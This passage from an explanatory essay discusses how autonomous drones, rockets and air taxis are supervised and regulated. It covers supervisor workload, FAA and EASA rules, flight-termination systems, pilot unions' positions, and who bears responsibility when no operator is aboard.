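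| Drones per supervisor | Requests per hour | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Dangerous errors corrected without a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 79% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 77% |
| 100 | 5 | 25% | 61% |

Even with ten drones, a fifth of the dangerous errors are not corrected in time. Nearly all of these failures result from silent errors and wrong responses rather than the number of drones, so a rule that limits only the number of drones per supervisor would leave most of the problem unsolved.

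The table also assumes that requests arrive independently. If a storm makes 20 drones request help at once, the last one waits 57 minutes. A drone that cannot land or hold safely by itself for that long effectively has no supervisor.

American rules require most drone pilots to keep the aircraft in sight unless the FAA grants an exception. In August 2025 the agency proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Under that proposal, the manufacturer would declare that the drone meets accepted standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. The operating company would appoint an operations supervisor, who answers for all its flights, and flight coordinators, who watch them. Neither would need a pilot's licence. A final rule may divide the duties differently, but under the proposal safety would depend mostly on the company and the equipment rather than the individual's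 skill.

In Europe, companies that fly drones in the middle category of risk, called "specific", assess each kind of operation by a common method. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes its purpose as determining how much evidence and assurance the risk calls for. The risk depends on where the drone flies as well as on how often it fails. Suppose that a drone falls out of the sky once in 10,000 hours and endangers anyone within an area of ten square metres. The expected number of people it hits is

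failures per hour × people per square metre × area in square metres

Over farmland with ten people per square kilometre, this gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10 = 10⁻⁸ per hour. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the figure for the same drone is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 500 times as high.

Proof of safety therefore does not always have to rest entirely on the system. A regulator can accept a fairly unreliable drone with no supervisor if its route keeps it away from people. Safety then depends on the route planner, who has to know how the drone fails and how far it may drift when it does.

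### Ending the flight of a rocket

If a rocket leaves its planned path, a flight-termination system destroys it or shuts down its engines before it can reach populated areas. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watched the tracking data and sent the command by radio. Many rockets now carry an automatic system, which needs no machine learning because its onboard computers compare position and speed with limits that engineers load before launch.

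The FAA approves a rocket's flight termination system as part of a launch licence, under Part 450 of its space regulations, and issues no type certificate for the rocket. The licence caps expected public casualties at one in 10,000 per launch. Where a failure could endanger many people, the termination system needs a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so companies combine component tests with analysis.

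In SpaceX's first full Starship test, in April 2023, the automatic destruct system ordered the rocket's destruction and the charges went off, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. A safety officer with a radio would have fired the same charges and waited just as long. The engineers had misjudged how the structure would break up, and no supervisor could have corrected that error during the flight.

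The approach works without an operator because ending the flight is always acceptable and the company has cleared the area below. An aircraft with passengers has no equivalent. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi argues that for air taxis without a pilot, regulators must define the machines' authority as well as certify them. An air taxi may be able to calculate a new route when circumstances change, but someone must still decide in advance whether it may take that route and who bears the risk.

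### Whether to keep a supervisor anyway

Pilots' organisations want people to stay in command whatever the evidence about the machine. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) and the European Cockpit Association make this demand in a joint paper that African Pilot (2026) summarises. IFALPA also welcomed EASA's study of flying airliners with one pilot at the controls, which ended in June 2025. According to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, it sees the outcome as proof that its safety concerns are real. The researchers could not show that, with present cockpits, single-pilot flights would be as safe as two-pilot flights. Pilots have an obvious interest in the question, but the study supports them on the narrower point that anyone who wants to remove a person has to show what replaces them.

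The best argument for relying on an operator's understanding is the unforeseen failure, as on the Qantas flight. The argument applies when the operator has independent information and enough time to use it. The Qantas pilots could feel the aircraft pitch and see the horizon, and they had enough height to recover.

Others hold that a supervisor without these advantages adds little safety. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that routine human approval of every output "supplies no oversight at all". If the safety assessment counts this person as a safeguard, designers also have less reason to build the protection into the aircraft.

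*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for autonomous weapons. The system's behaviour should respond to human reasons, and it should be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. If a drone flies into a crane, the supervisor of 100 aircraft probably fails the second condition, but the manager who approved the route and the alert settings may well meet it. If so, responsibility should lie with the manager and the company.

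A supervisor seems worth keeping, and worth some credit in the safety assessment, if the company can show through tests that the person catches errors. The tests could use false outputs during ordinary shifts, like those proposed for pilots' simulator training. If supervisors reject few of them, their presence should not count as a protection, and the company should not hold them responsible for accidents. The tests would also show whether supervisors' skills decay. In EASA's 2025 survey of aviation professionals, participants feared that people would lose knowledge and abilities as AI took over their tasks, but the survey did not measure whether they do.

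### Who has to understand a flight that nobody operates

When an aircraft has no operator during the flight, the decisions that depended on the operator's knowledge pass to other people.

| Who | What they decide | What they have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, drone company or launch company | Whether to use the system on a route or mission | Where it fails and how badly |
| Dispatcher | Whether this flight may leave | The limits of the operational design domain (ODD), today's conditions and the installed version of the model |
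| Maintainer | Whether the aircraft is fit to fly | Which repairs change what the component receives as input |
| Air traffic controller or rescue crew | How to deal with the aircraft | What it will do next, and what its messages mean |
| Investigator | What went wrong | The recorded inputs and outputs |
| Regulator | Whether the approval still holds | How performance in service compares with the original evidence |

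Maintainers are easy to overlook. Replacing a camera or lens might affect the guidance of an aircraft that lands by camera, since even a new camera of the same type may render colours slightly differently. Mechanics have no reason to expect this from their work on conventional aircraft, so the manufacturer has to say which changes call for a new check.

Most of these people have hours or days to decide. A dispatcher can therefore use detailed explanations that would distract a pilot on final approach, such as a chart of errors by runway and time of day. Moving the decision to the ground makes this possible, but the dispatcher cannot see the runway, and conditions may change after take-off.

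The regulator and the company can also see patterns that no single crew would notice. Suppose the evidence for approval supported a rate of one bad landing in 1,000, but the fleet has had eight in 2,000. If the original rate were right, a result at least this bad would happen by chance about one time in 900, so the rate is almost certainly wrong or conditions have changed. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect degraded performance and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service.

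Without a pilot, however, bad landings that end harmlessly are harder to count. A pilot who rejects wrong guidance and lands by eye can file a report, but when a pilotless aircraft drifts 15 metres to one side and still stops on the runway, the drift goes unreported unless something other than the learned component measures it. Companies that remove the pilot have to install a system that measures drift and assign someone to read the results, or the first bad landing they hear about may be a crash.
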